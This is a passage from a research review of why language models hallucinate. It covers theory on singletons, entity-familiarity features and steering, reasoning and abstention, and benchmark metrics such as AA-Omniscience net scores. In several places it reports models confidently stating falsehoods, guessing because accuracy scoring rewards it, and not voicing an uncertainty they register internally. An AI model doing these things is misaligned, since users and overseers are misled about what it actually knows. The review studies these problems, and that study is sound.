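They then fine-tuned four small transformer models on 10,000 invented biographies, using four wordings and varying the share of singletons from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on fewer singletons again made fewer false statements. With singletons at about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut T5-Small's false statements by roughly 40%. But the same late repetition increased false statements in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Only early repetition helped those models, reducing their false statements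 by 8% to 10%.

These reductions apply to text that a model writes freely. Extra weight makes the model more likely to produce facts it has learned well, but does not teach it the ones it lacks. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-Small for particular facts, the late repetition left its error rate about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept lowering it slowly. They also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. Making a model more likely to state facts about other people does little for a user who asks about an obscure person.

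### When a model says something new

Poor calibration can reduce false statements, but Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that a model can avoid them entirely only if it never says anything new. They define the *innovation rate* as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training text. Since the theory assumes that all training statements are true, every false statement is an innovation. They prove that the reverse is nearly true.

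Let *T* be the largest possible number of true statements and *U* the number of unseen ones, true or false. With probability at least 1 − δ,

rate of false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *T*/(δ*U*))

If *T*/*U* is one in a million and δ is 0.01, at least 99.99% of the new statements are false. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements puts most of it on false ones, because so few are true. If it concentrates on a few instead, it has no basis for choosing them, so they are almost certainly false too.

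The bound has no term for the size of the training text. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound with weaker assumptions has a correction that grows with the amount of text, so enough text might still have removed the problem, even for a model that kept making new statements. Das and Srivastava's result rules this out.

Their experiment is weaker evidence. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of outputs that were new was close to the share that human and AI judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true.

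The near-equality of innovation and falsehood assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. But real facts are often related, so models can guess a place's country from its name, or a drug's class from the ending of its name, more accurately than chance. Kalai and Vempala allow some unseen statements to be more likely than average, but their bound weakens as that difference grows.

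In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption for some unseen statements. They suppose that the training text makes these statements plausible candidates without settling whether they are true. If each candidate has a 20% chance of being true, a model that proposes candidates can expect one discovery for every four falsehoods, and at 50% it can expect one discovery for every falsehood. They prove that the probability of discovery also has upper and lower limits that rise with the share of singletons.

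They tested this by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, on data in which the share of items seen only once ranged from 0 to 100%. In one task, the models had to name a material from its chemical elements, its properties and a description of its crystal structure that left out the composition. The test materials entered a public database after the models' training cutoffs. In the other task, the models had to find a single edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a specified pattern of gene regulation.

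In both tasks, models trained on more singletons made more discoveries. The pattern persisted for materials when the researchers kept the number of chemical systems (sets of elements) constant, so greater variety in the data cannot explain it. Training for three or five passes over the same data removed the pattern and made calibration worse at high singleton shares, as the theory predicts.

When gpt-oss-20b had to identify unseen materials from the same database snapshot as its training data, a higher share of singletons brought both more discoveries and more false proposals. A singleton here is a chemical system that occurs once, not a fact stated once, so the result is weak evidence about how often a model gets birthdays wrong. But it suggests that suppressing everything new would also suppress some correct inferences.

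### Objections to applying the theorems

The theorems set no minimum error rate for the chatbots people use, because chatbots go through further training that can reduce both their false statements and their calibration. Kalai and Vempala say so, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes the errors as inevitable only for base models, which have had no further training. The theorems still explain why later training has errors to correct, even when the original training text contains none.

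A model can also avoid the bound by abstaining. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" otherwise. It would never make a false statement, but it would be badly miscalibrated, because the training text would answer many of the questions on which it abstained. In its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI likewise rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that models can abstain when uncertain. However, the program could not offer informed guesses, some of which would be right.

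The theorems are hard to apply to real text because writers can state one fact in many ways. Kalai and Vempala count pieces of information, so ten wordings of the same birthday count as one fact that appears ten times. A developer who counted sentences instead would find ten singletons and overestimate the missing mass. The later theorem assumes that each fact has only one wording. The paper that presents it suggests that several wordings would lead to more errors, but does not prove this. Miao and Kearns found the same general relationship with four wordings, which is reassuring, but facts on the web are worded in far more ways.

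Copying causes a further problem because a hundred websites may print the same press release, so their statements are not independent draws. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton. The measured share of singletons therefore depends partly on how they clean the text. None of these papers measures that share for the training text of a commercial model. The 20% in the birthday example is hypothetical, and the experimenters chose the shares in their tests.

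The missing mass also describes new text from the same source, but users may ask about different things. If they ask about obscure people more often than writers mention them, the share of questions whose answers are missing will be higher than the Good-Turing estimate.

### Which errors are forced

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about birthdays, and the training text contains no information about 200 of the answers. Without search, a model could not answer those 200 reliably, however well it reasoned or was calibrated. If it guessed every time, it would give on average about 0.5 correct answers and more than 199 false ones. If it abstained instead, it would give no false answers to those questions, and its overall accuracy would be about 0.05 percentage points lower than with guessing. Developers cannot avoid the loss of accuracy compared with a fully informed model, but their training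 and instructions determine whether the model guesses or abstains.

When the text contains clues to a missing answer, developers must decide how confident a model should be before it answers. A lower threshold produces more correct inferences but also more false ones. Labelling an inference as a guess can make it useful without presenting it as knowledge.

The theorems do not imply that a model must make errors about the singletons themselves. The matching program for birthdays answers every singleton correctly and gives false answers only to questions that its training text never answered. Real models often fail on facts that appear once or even ten times, because the models are too small to store those facts or cannot recall them. These errors add to the unavoidable minimum, and larger models or better recall can reduce them.

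In theory, a program can easily abstain on exactly the right questions by checking whether its training examples include an answer. A language model has no list of its training examples to check, so it needs another signal that an answer is missing.

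## Why a model answers when it does not know

A model can lack a fact and still avoid a false answer if something inside it registers the gap and leads it to abstain.

The best-studied sign that a model may not know an answer is an unfamiliar name. But a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. If a composer's name appeared in a few concert listings in the training data, the model may recognise it without having any information about where the composer was born. A model that uses familiarity to decide whether to answer should therefore decline questions about unfamiliar names, answer correctly about famous ones, and often give wrong answers about names in between.

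### Internal features for known and unknown names

For each token it reads, a model computes a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites this list as a combination of many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this tool on Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

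Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four entity types. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another responds to the made-up names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-entity features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' cutoff.

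The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model abstain almost every time. Removing its direction from the model's weights greatly reduced abstention, while strengthening the known-entity feature reduced it slightly. In one example, the model declined to say anything about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

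Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which had not yet been trained to respond to users. Later training therefore seems to have given an existing signal a new use. The signal also affects recall. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the parts of the model that look up attributes drew less information from the name.

A model can contain this signal and still report it incorrectly. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities.

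### Abstention as the default

Researchers at Anthropic traced a more complete mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definite record of him. Without the chat format, it completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

The difference appears to come from a default of declining to answer. In a chat, features that represent being unable to answer are active for any question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name activates known-entity features, which suppress those features. For Michael Jordan, the suppression was strong enough for Haiku to answer "Basketball".

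When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing the same features for Jordan sometimes produced words that expressed uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity. The mechanism is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

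Known-entity features account for one natural error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it abstained. The known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku abstain. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to turn off Haiku's default of abstaining, although Haiku could not produce a correct title.

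### The signal in newer models

Newer models contain a similar signal, but many do not act on it. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested twelve models from four families on 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, plus 240 invented ones. A simple classifier read each model's activations before the model produced a word. In the largest model of each family, it separated real from invented names with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier given only the spelling reached 0.79, so the activations contain information beyond unusual letter patterns.

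Three of those four models never abstained in 1,600 answers each. The fourth, Gemma-4-12B, abstained in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their occupation, but in only 3% of its answers about real cities. That gap suggests that it learned to abstain more readily on questions about people, as well as when a name is unfamiliar.

Brzezinka could control whether Gemma-4-12B abstained by pushing its activations along a single direction at one layer. A push towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. A push towards "familiar" cut abstention on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, invented biographies instead. Random pushes of the same size never caused an abstention and often produced broken text. The experiment used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it, so it may overstate the effect.

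Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, separated the decision to abstain from the knowledge behind it. Shifting Qwen3-1.7B's activations away from abstention turned most of its abstentions into confabulations but left its correct answers intact. Shifting them toward abstention made most confabulations begin like an abstention, but only about a third ended as one. Forcing the model to begin with the opening words of an abstention, without changing its activations, produced abstentions just as often.

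### Why half-familiar names should produce the most false answers

As before, let *c* be the share of a model's answers that are correct. If the model answers a share *a* of all questions, its rate of false answers per question is *a* × (1 − *c*). Both *a* and *c* should rise as a name becomes more familiar, but a higher *a* raises that rate while a higher *c* lowers it. The table gives an invented example.

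| Name | Answered (*a*) | Correct when answered (*c*) | False answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Half-familiar | 70% | 30% | 49% |
| Famous | 98% | 95% | 5% |

Other numbers also produce a peak. If the model's readiness to answer equalled its accuracy (*a* = *c*), the rate would be *c*(1 − *c*), which is zero when *c* is 0 or 1 and peaks at 25% when *c* is 1/2. The peak would be higher if a name became familiar before the model learned many facts about it. With *a* = √*c*, for example, it is 38%, when a third of answers are correct.

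The prediction applies only to models that abstain on unfamiliar names. If a model always answers, *a* is 1 and the rate is 1 − *c*, which is highest for unknown names.

### How far behaviour bears this out

As expected, models that always answer are wrong more often about obscure entities. Bielik-11B, a Polish model that never abstained in Brzezinka's test, answered correctly 6% of the time for the least-read tenth of entities and 68% for the most-read tenth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Llama 3 8B, which was wrong in 95% of its answers about the least popular subjects and 48% about the most popular.

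The evidence on models that abstain is mixed. Kazei's figures imply that Qwen3-1.7B gave false answers to 38% of questions about well-known facts, 67% about obscure ones and 50% about events after its cutoff. This is the predicted pattern, but familiarity may not be the cause. The model abstained 147 times, always on questions about events after its cutoff. Nearly all of those questions mention a year, and Kazei wrote many of them to elicit abstentions. The model never abstained on the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts.

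Two tests of Gemma-4-12B gave conflicting results. In one, with 42 athletes in each group, it abstained on 81% of the obscure real athletes and 64% of the invented ones. This contradicts the prediction, but the groups are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. In Brzezinka's larger test, it abstained on 44% of questions about real entities and 61.5% of those about invented ones. About nine in ten of the answers it did give about real entities were wrong. It therefore gave false answers to roughly half of the questions about real entities and 38.5% of those about invented ones, which fits the prediction. The real entities ranged from obscure to popular, so these totals can't be used to locate a peak in false answers.

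Other results fit parts of the predicted curve. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often on invented items than on obscure real ones. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether models recognise particular people and found that they abstained most often on the least recognised groups, although some models always produced a biography. Bang and colleagues reason that a model can detect that it lacks information about rarely mentioned places and has enough information about often mentioned ones to spot a fake, so it would make the most errors on places mentioned moderately often. These results make a peak in errors plausible for models that abstain on unfamiliar names, but they don't establish how obscure a name must be to fall at that peak.

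Familiarity cannot be the only influence on whether a model answers, because models answer some kinds of question about invented subjects more readily than others, even though all the subjects are equally unknown. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 15 types of fact about such subjects, such as which constellation contains the star Bolo-03459. For some types of fact, a model can get from its representation of any subject to the answer by roughly the same simple calculation, which it can also apply to a meaningless name. The better such a calculation fitted a type of fact, the more often models tended to invent an answer (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model).

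### Plausible errors about familiar names

False answers about familiar subjects often draw on a real association with the subject, as Haiku's answer about Karpathy did. In the Llama 3 8B results, such errors made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of those about the most popular. A warning signal based on familiarity would miss many of these errors.

*Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40% to 70% of wrong answers named an entity more popular than the correct one. This suggests that models fall back on well-known names, although random guesses would also often name a more popular entity when the correct answer is obscure. Between 20% and 40% of wrong answers named something that appears with the subject more often than the correct answer does.

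Asking a model the same question again may expose fewer of its errors about popular entities than about rare ones. *DECK* (2026) sorted errors by the model's confidence and by whether it repeated the same answer. In all three models tested, the most common error about popular entities was to give the same wrong answer confidently each time (53% to 87% of a small sample of 45). For rare entities, the most common error was to give answers that varied between attempts (38% to 50%).

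### Confident errors before and after later training

Later training teaches some models to abstain, but it can also make their remaining errors more confident. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their chat versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It counted an answer as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. The base models made 38 to 104 confident errors each. The chat versions made 560 to 2,061 each, 10 to 35 times as many as their base models.

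Confident correct answers also increased, but by less. In the main results, 96% to 97% of the base models' confident answers were correct, compared with 74% to 89% for the chat versions. On PopQA, confident errors peaked for subjects with 10 to 10,000 monthly page views. This fits the half-familiar prediction loosely, because the range is very wide and the test included no invented names.

These figures call for some caution because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The main results show accuracy falling by 8 to 11 points after later training, but the breakdown by dataset shows it rising by 9 to 15. Confident errors increase at least sevenfold in both. Chat models were also prompted to reply with only the entity's name, which discouraged abstention. The experiment therefore measures how confident models are when pressed to answer, and is weak evidence of how often they would abstain in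 ordinary use.

Huang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example responses, 621 after training on preferences between responses, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

The researchers took the confident errors of two chat models and checked where the first token of the correct answer ranked among all the tokens the model could have produced.

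| Model and questions | Median rank of correct token | Correct token in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 42 | 21% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 6 | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16 | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 5 | 56% |

Huang and colleagues treat PopQA facts as obscure and TriviaQA facts as common. They conclude that models often retain the common facts they get wrong but lack the obscure ones. This agrees with evidence that small models lack many rare facts. However, the two datasets also differ in wording and in the clues their questions give. Even rank 42 is near the top of Mistral-7B's 32,768 tokens, and a model could rank the start of a common first name that high without any information about the person.

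Later training does not seem to erase the internal difference between correct and false answers. A classifier applied to the middle layers of Mistral-7B separated confident correct answers from confident errors about as well after preference training (AUC 0.77 to 0.79) as before it (0.75 to 0.78). A common way to detect errors without access to a model's internals is to compare its repeated answers to the same question. The AUC of this method fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51, close to chance, for chat versions, because the chat versions usually repeated the same false answer.

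### Whether reasoning makes models abstain less

Training models to reason can make them less likely to abstain, even though reasoning gives a model a chance to detect that it lacks a fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from.

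Letting the reasoning model s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed level or fell. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Uncertainty in the reasoning was often missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem cannot be solved but do not say so.

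The type of training may matter more than the reasoning itself. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 and found that training on examples and preferences mostly made the model abstain more often, whereas reinforcement learning with checked answers made it abstain less. They suspect that rewarding definite correct answers discourages models from admitting uncertainty, much as benchmarks that reward guessing do. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

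Most of these questions lack necessary information or rest on a false assumption, so the 24% figure is not an estimate for obscure entities. For such entities, Fan and colleagues found that more reasoning had opposite effects in different models. Abstaining less can also be an improvement if reasoning has helped the model recall the fact. Testers can tell only by counting correct and false answers separately.

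### What small models leave uncertain about frontier systems

Most of the experiments on activations used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The main exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a now-old model tested on a handful of prompts. Frontier models have stored most facts from little-read Wikipedia pages, so the names only half-familiar to them are probably much more obscure. A test that finds the peak for an 8-billion-parameter model could miss it in a frontier model.

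Abstention also has to be measured separately in each model, because Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-12B are similar in size and both encode whether a name is real, yet only Gemma-4-12B abstained. Outsiders can measure how often a closed model abstains, but they cannot read its activations to tell whether it answered falsely because it had no internal warning signal or because it failed to use one.

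## How scoring separates false answers from admissions of ignorance

Accuracy doesn't distinguish abstentions from false answers, so testers have to count false answers separately. They divide that count by different totals, so the same model can have a low rate of false answers on one measure and a high rate on another.

### Four measures from the same answers

Suppose a grader sorts a model's *N* responses into *C* correct, *P* partly correct, *F* false and *D* abstentions. The table applies four measures to two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* takes the results from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the company's report on how it tested the model. GPT-5-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% falsely, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% falsely, and abstained on 1%.

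| Measure | Formula | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *C* / *N* | 22% | 24% |
| Share of false answers | *F* / *N* | 26% | 75% |
| False answers among attempts | *F* / (*C* + *P* + *F*) | 54% | 76% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | *F* / (*P* + *F* + *D*) | 33% | 99% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

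The third measure matters most to a user who has just received a definite answer, because it is the chance that such an answer is false. The fourth comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge. It is the share of false answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right.

Other researchers define "hallucination rate" differently. Kalai and colleagues use it for the share of all questions that get false answers. PhantomBench counts every reply that is not an abstention. Because its concepts are invented, the second and fourth measures are equal there, but they can differ widely on ordinary questions.

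Since *P* + *F* + *D* equals *N* − *C*, the measures are related:

*F*/*N* = (*N* − *C*)/*N* × *F*/(*N* − *C*)

share of false answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

A model with 68% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate gives false answers to 22.4% of all questions (0.32 × 0.70). A model with 45% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate gives false answers to 2.2% (0.55 × 0.04). If the 45% and 4% are rounded to whole percentages, the second model's true share could be from 1.9% to 2.5%.

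### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then removed ambiguous ones and used existing models' answers to keep the test difficult (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). One question asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

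Models answer without search. The prompt tells them to admit when they do not know, because that is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the replies. For example, if the reference answer is 24.8, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is false.

The benchmark's main result is a *net score*, which awards one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a false answer and gives nothing for a partial answer or an abstention:

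net score = 100 × (*C* − *F*) / *N*

A score of zero means the model gave as many false answers as correct ones. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave about 39 false answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 49.

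Scores rose quickly over the next year. In the last results on the original questions of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, at 44. In October 2026, version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy to tell strong models apart. It has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it than on the original, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

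Some of the questions are public, so developers could train models on them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports little sign that this has distorted the results. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

### The latest standings

The table combines the latest published figures with others calculated from them, which are in italics. For example, a net score and a hallucination rate together determine accuracy. With all three written as fractions,

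accuracy = (net score + rate) / (1 + rate)

| Model | Accuracy | Share of false answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | *59%* | *5%* | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | *66% or less* | *18% or less* | *53% or less* | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | *22%* | *69%* | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | *48% or less* | *2% to 4%* | 4% | *46 or less* |

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy. Argon's net score is not among the top three, so its accuracy can be at most about 48%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 therefore gives at least 20 more correct answers than Argon, but also roughly 18 to 20 more false ones.

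A model with a low hallucination rate can still give mostly false answers. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), credited Claude 4.5 Haiku with the lowest rate at the time, 26%. But Haiku's accuracy was only 16%, so it answered about 22% of all questions falsely, the same share as Fable 5.1 on the newer version. Excluding partly correct answers, about 58% of Haiku's answers were false, compared with 24% of Fable 5.1's. The question sets differed, but the comparison illustrates how much the choice of denominator matters.

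The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 68 of 100 questions correctly and 22 falsely, and abstains on the other ten. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 69%. If it then learns the answers to five of the ten questions it abstained on, the rate rises to 22/27, or 81%, even though it still gives 22 false answers.

Artificial Analysis uses both measures in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, giving accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. In the example, the five new correct answers would add 0.5 points for accuracy and subtract about 0.6 for the higher hallucination rate, so the model would score slightly lower despite making no new errors.

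### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a model has a probability *q* of guessing an answer correctly. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a guess earns *q* points on average and an abstention earns zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever *q* is above zero, even when the model is choosing among 365 possible birthdays.

If a false answer costs *L* points, a guess earns on average

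*q* − *L*(1 − *q*)

The expected score from answering is positive only when *q*, the probability of being right, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, as in the net score, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of three points raises that threshold to 75%, and nine points to 90%.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four well-known leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine of them, including the science exam GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users' requests out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply that contains factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer can outscore an admission of ignorance.

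Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine, also publishes a calibration error, which compares the confidence a model states with how often it is right. This does not separate false answers from admissions of ignorance, because a model could answer every question falsely, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero.

Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so a method that reduces false answers may appear to make the model worse. Kalai and colleagues demonstrated this on SimpleQA by having a model answer each question twice, judge whether its two answers agree, and abstain if they don't. The table shows results without and with this check. The shares of false answers are calculated from the published accuracies and net scores.

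| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | False without check | False with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 19 false answers per 100 questions but also removed 10 correct ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

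### Stating the penalty in the question

The idea of penalizing wrong answers is old, but graders have usually done it without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose *open-rubric* questions, which state the scoring rule alongside the question. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and abstain when the penalty is large, as a student does in an exam with known marking rules.

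In their experiment, the instructions offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. If abstaining earns 75% credit, for instance, a guess is worthwhile only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. All four models abstained more as the credit rose. When the instructions stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero.

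At zero penalty, the researchers replaced the instruction to abstain when the two answers disagreed with an instruction to choose the better one. Accuracy rose by one or two points. This shows that a second attempt helps a little when a model must answer, but it doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

Stating the rule also did not make the models abstain often enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. They responded to the penalties but overestimated how often they were right.

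A model that behaves well under a stated rule may also not do so in ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because users rarely say how confident an answer should be. The model has to judge from the request that a lift's weight limit calls for more certainty than the meaning of an acronym. Testing that judgment requires questions with no stated rule and a separate assessment of how much harm each error would do. Three categories also leave no room for a useful reply such as "I would guess 1840, but I'm not sure".

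### Whether the penalty is arbitrary

One objection to penalties for false answers is that nobody can say how large they should be. Their size does affect rankings. The table below gives each model's accuracy minus *L* times its share of false answers, in points per 100 questions. Argon's exact accuracy cannot be calculated from the figures above, so the last row uses a hypothetical model with Argon's 4% hallucination rate and an assumed accuracy of 45%.

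| | No penalty | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 | 17 |
| Hypothetical model | 45 | 43 | 38 | 25 |

Fable 5.1 leads if errors carry no penalty, Carbon leads at penalties of one and three, and the most cautious model leads at nine. Ranking models by accuracy also means choosing a penalty, in this case zero, which is hard to defend for questions about drug doses but may be quite reasonable for a pub quiz. If testers publish the shares of correct, partly correct and false answers and of abstentions, readers can choose a penalty that suits their purpose and calculate the scores themselves.

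This calculation assumes that the model would behave the same way whatever the penalty. Fable 5.1 might abstain far more if it were told that an error would lose nine points, so −130 is a poor prediction of its score on an open-rubric test with that penalty.

### Scoring well by refusing

A model can also get a good score by refusing to answer. One that abstained on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, which would have ranked it fourth of 36 at AA-Omniscience's launch. Jackson and colleagues reply that no model came close to this. The lowest attempt rate was 42% of the questions, and the next lowest was 65%. They also suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered everything with 50% accuracy would then score 25 instead of zero, while one that always abstained would still score zero.

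Better models have since weakened the objection to the net score, because a score of zero is now 46 points behind third place. The objection still applies to the hallucination rate. Before version 1.1, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model with about a billion parameters can store few obscure facts, so it presumably abstained on almost everything. Its low rate is good evidence of caution but doesn't show whether the model is useful, so the rate should be read together with accuracy.

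Even then, a model with low accuracy may lack the facts, or it may know them and decline to answer. An open-rubric test with no penalty for false answers can help separate the two, because the model is told to give its best guess every time. In Kalai and colleagues' own run of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% falsely under the usual instructions. When told to guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and 76.7% falsely. It attempted about 62 more questions per 100 and gained about six correct answers, so roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was right and most of its abstentions had been justified.

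The same instruction raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy more, from 37% to 46%. The model had been withholding a fair number of answers it could get right, so ordinary accuracy had understated its knowledge relative to the other models.

### What these measures still hide

All of these measures are averages, so they can hide a weakness on rare entities just as accuracy can. For example, a model with 45% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate on 3,000 questions would miss 1,650 questions and give false answers to 66 of them. If 60 of those were among 100 questions about rare diseases, the model would answer 60% of the rare-disease questions falsely but only 0.2% of the rest. The published figures would be the same if the false answers were spread evenly.

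Another problem with the hallucination rate is that it covers only the questions a model missed, so different models are measured on different questions. A knowledgeable model misses mainly the hardest questions, while a weaker model also misses many easier ones and may abstain on those more often. The table shows an invented test with 50 head questions and 50 tail questions.

| | Head: missed | Head: false | Tail: missed | Tail: false | Rate on head | Rate on tail | Overall rate |
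|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2 | 1 | 30 | 21 | 50% | 70% | 69% |
| Model Y | 40 | 22 | 40 | 30 | 55% | 75% | 65% |

Model X has a lower rate than Model Y on both head and tail questions and gives fewer false answers (22 versus 52), but its overall rate is higher because almost all the questions it misses are in the tail, where both models confabulate more. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Testers can detect it only if they know which questions belong to the tail.

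AA-Omniscience breaks results down by subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. But subject doesn't measure rarity, since law includes both famous constitutional cases and a dispute over an Arkansas farm. The questions are meant to be answerable only by experts, so many probably concern rare facts. Without a count of documents or page views for each question, readers can't tell from the scores whether a model's false answers cluster among the rarest facts.

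Choosing difficult questions also means that Fable 5.1's 22% does not estimate how often it gives users false answers. People ask easier questions, and they often use models that can search.

Factuality results in developers' own reports have similar limits. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports errors and abstentions on SimpleQA separately. Kalai and colleagues credit the net score to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and they cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure. Google researchers have produced SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions with corrected reference answers and fewer near-duplicates. These changes make the overall score more trustworthy, but an overall score on either version does not show the error rate for obscure entities, however it treats abstentions.

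## How a safety evaluation should sample rare cases

Before sampling rare cases, a tester has to decide which error rate to estimate, because the same answers can support several very different figures.

### Choosing the target quantity

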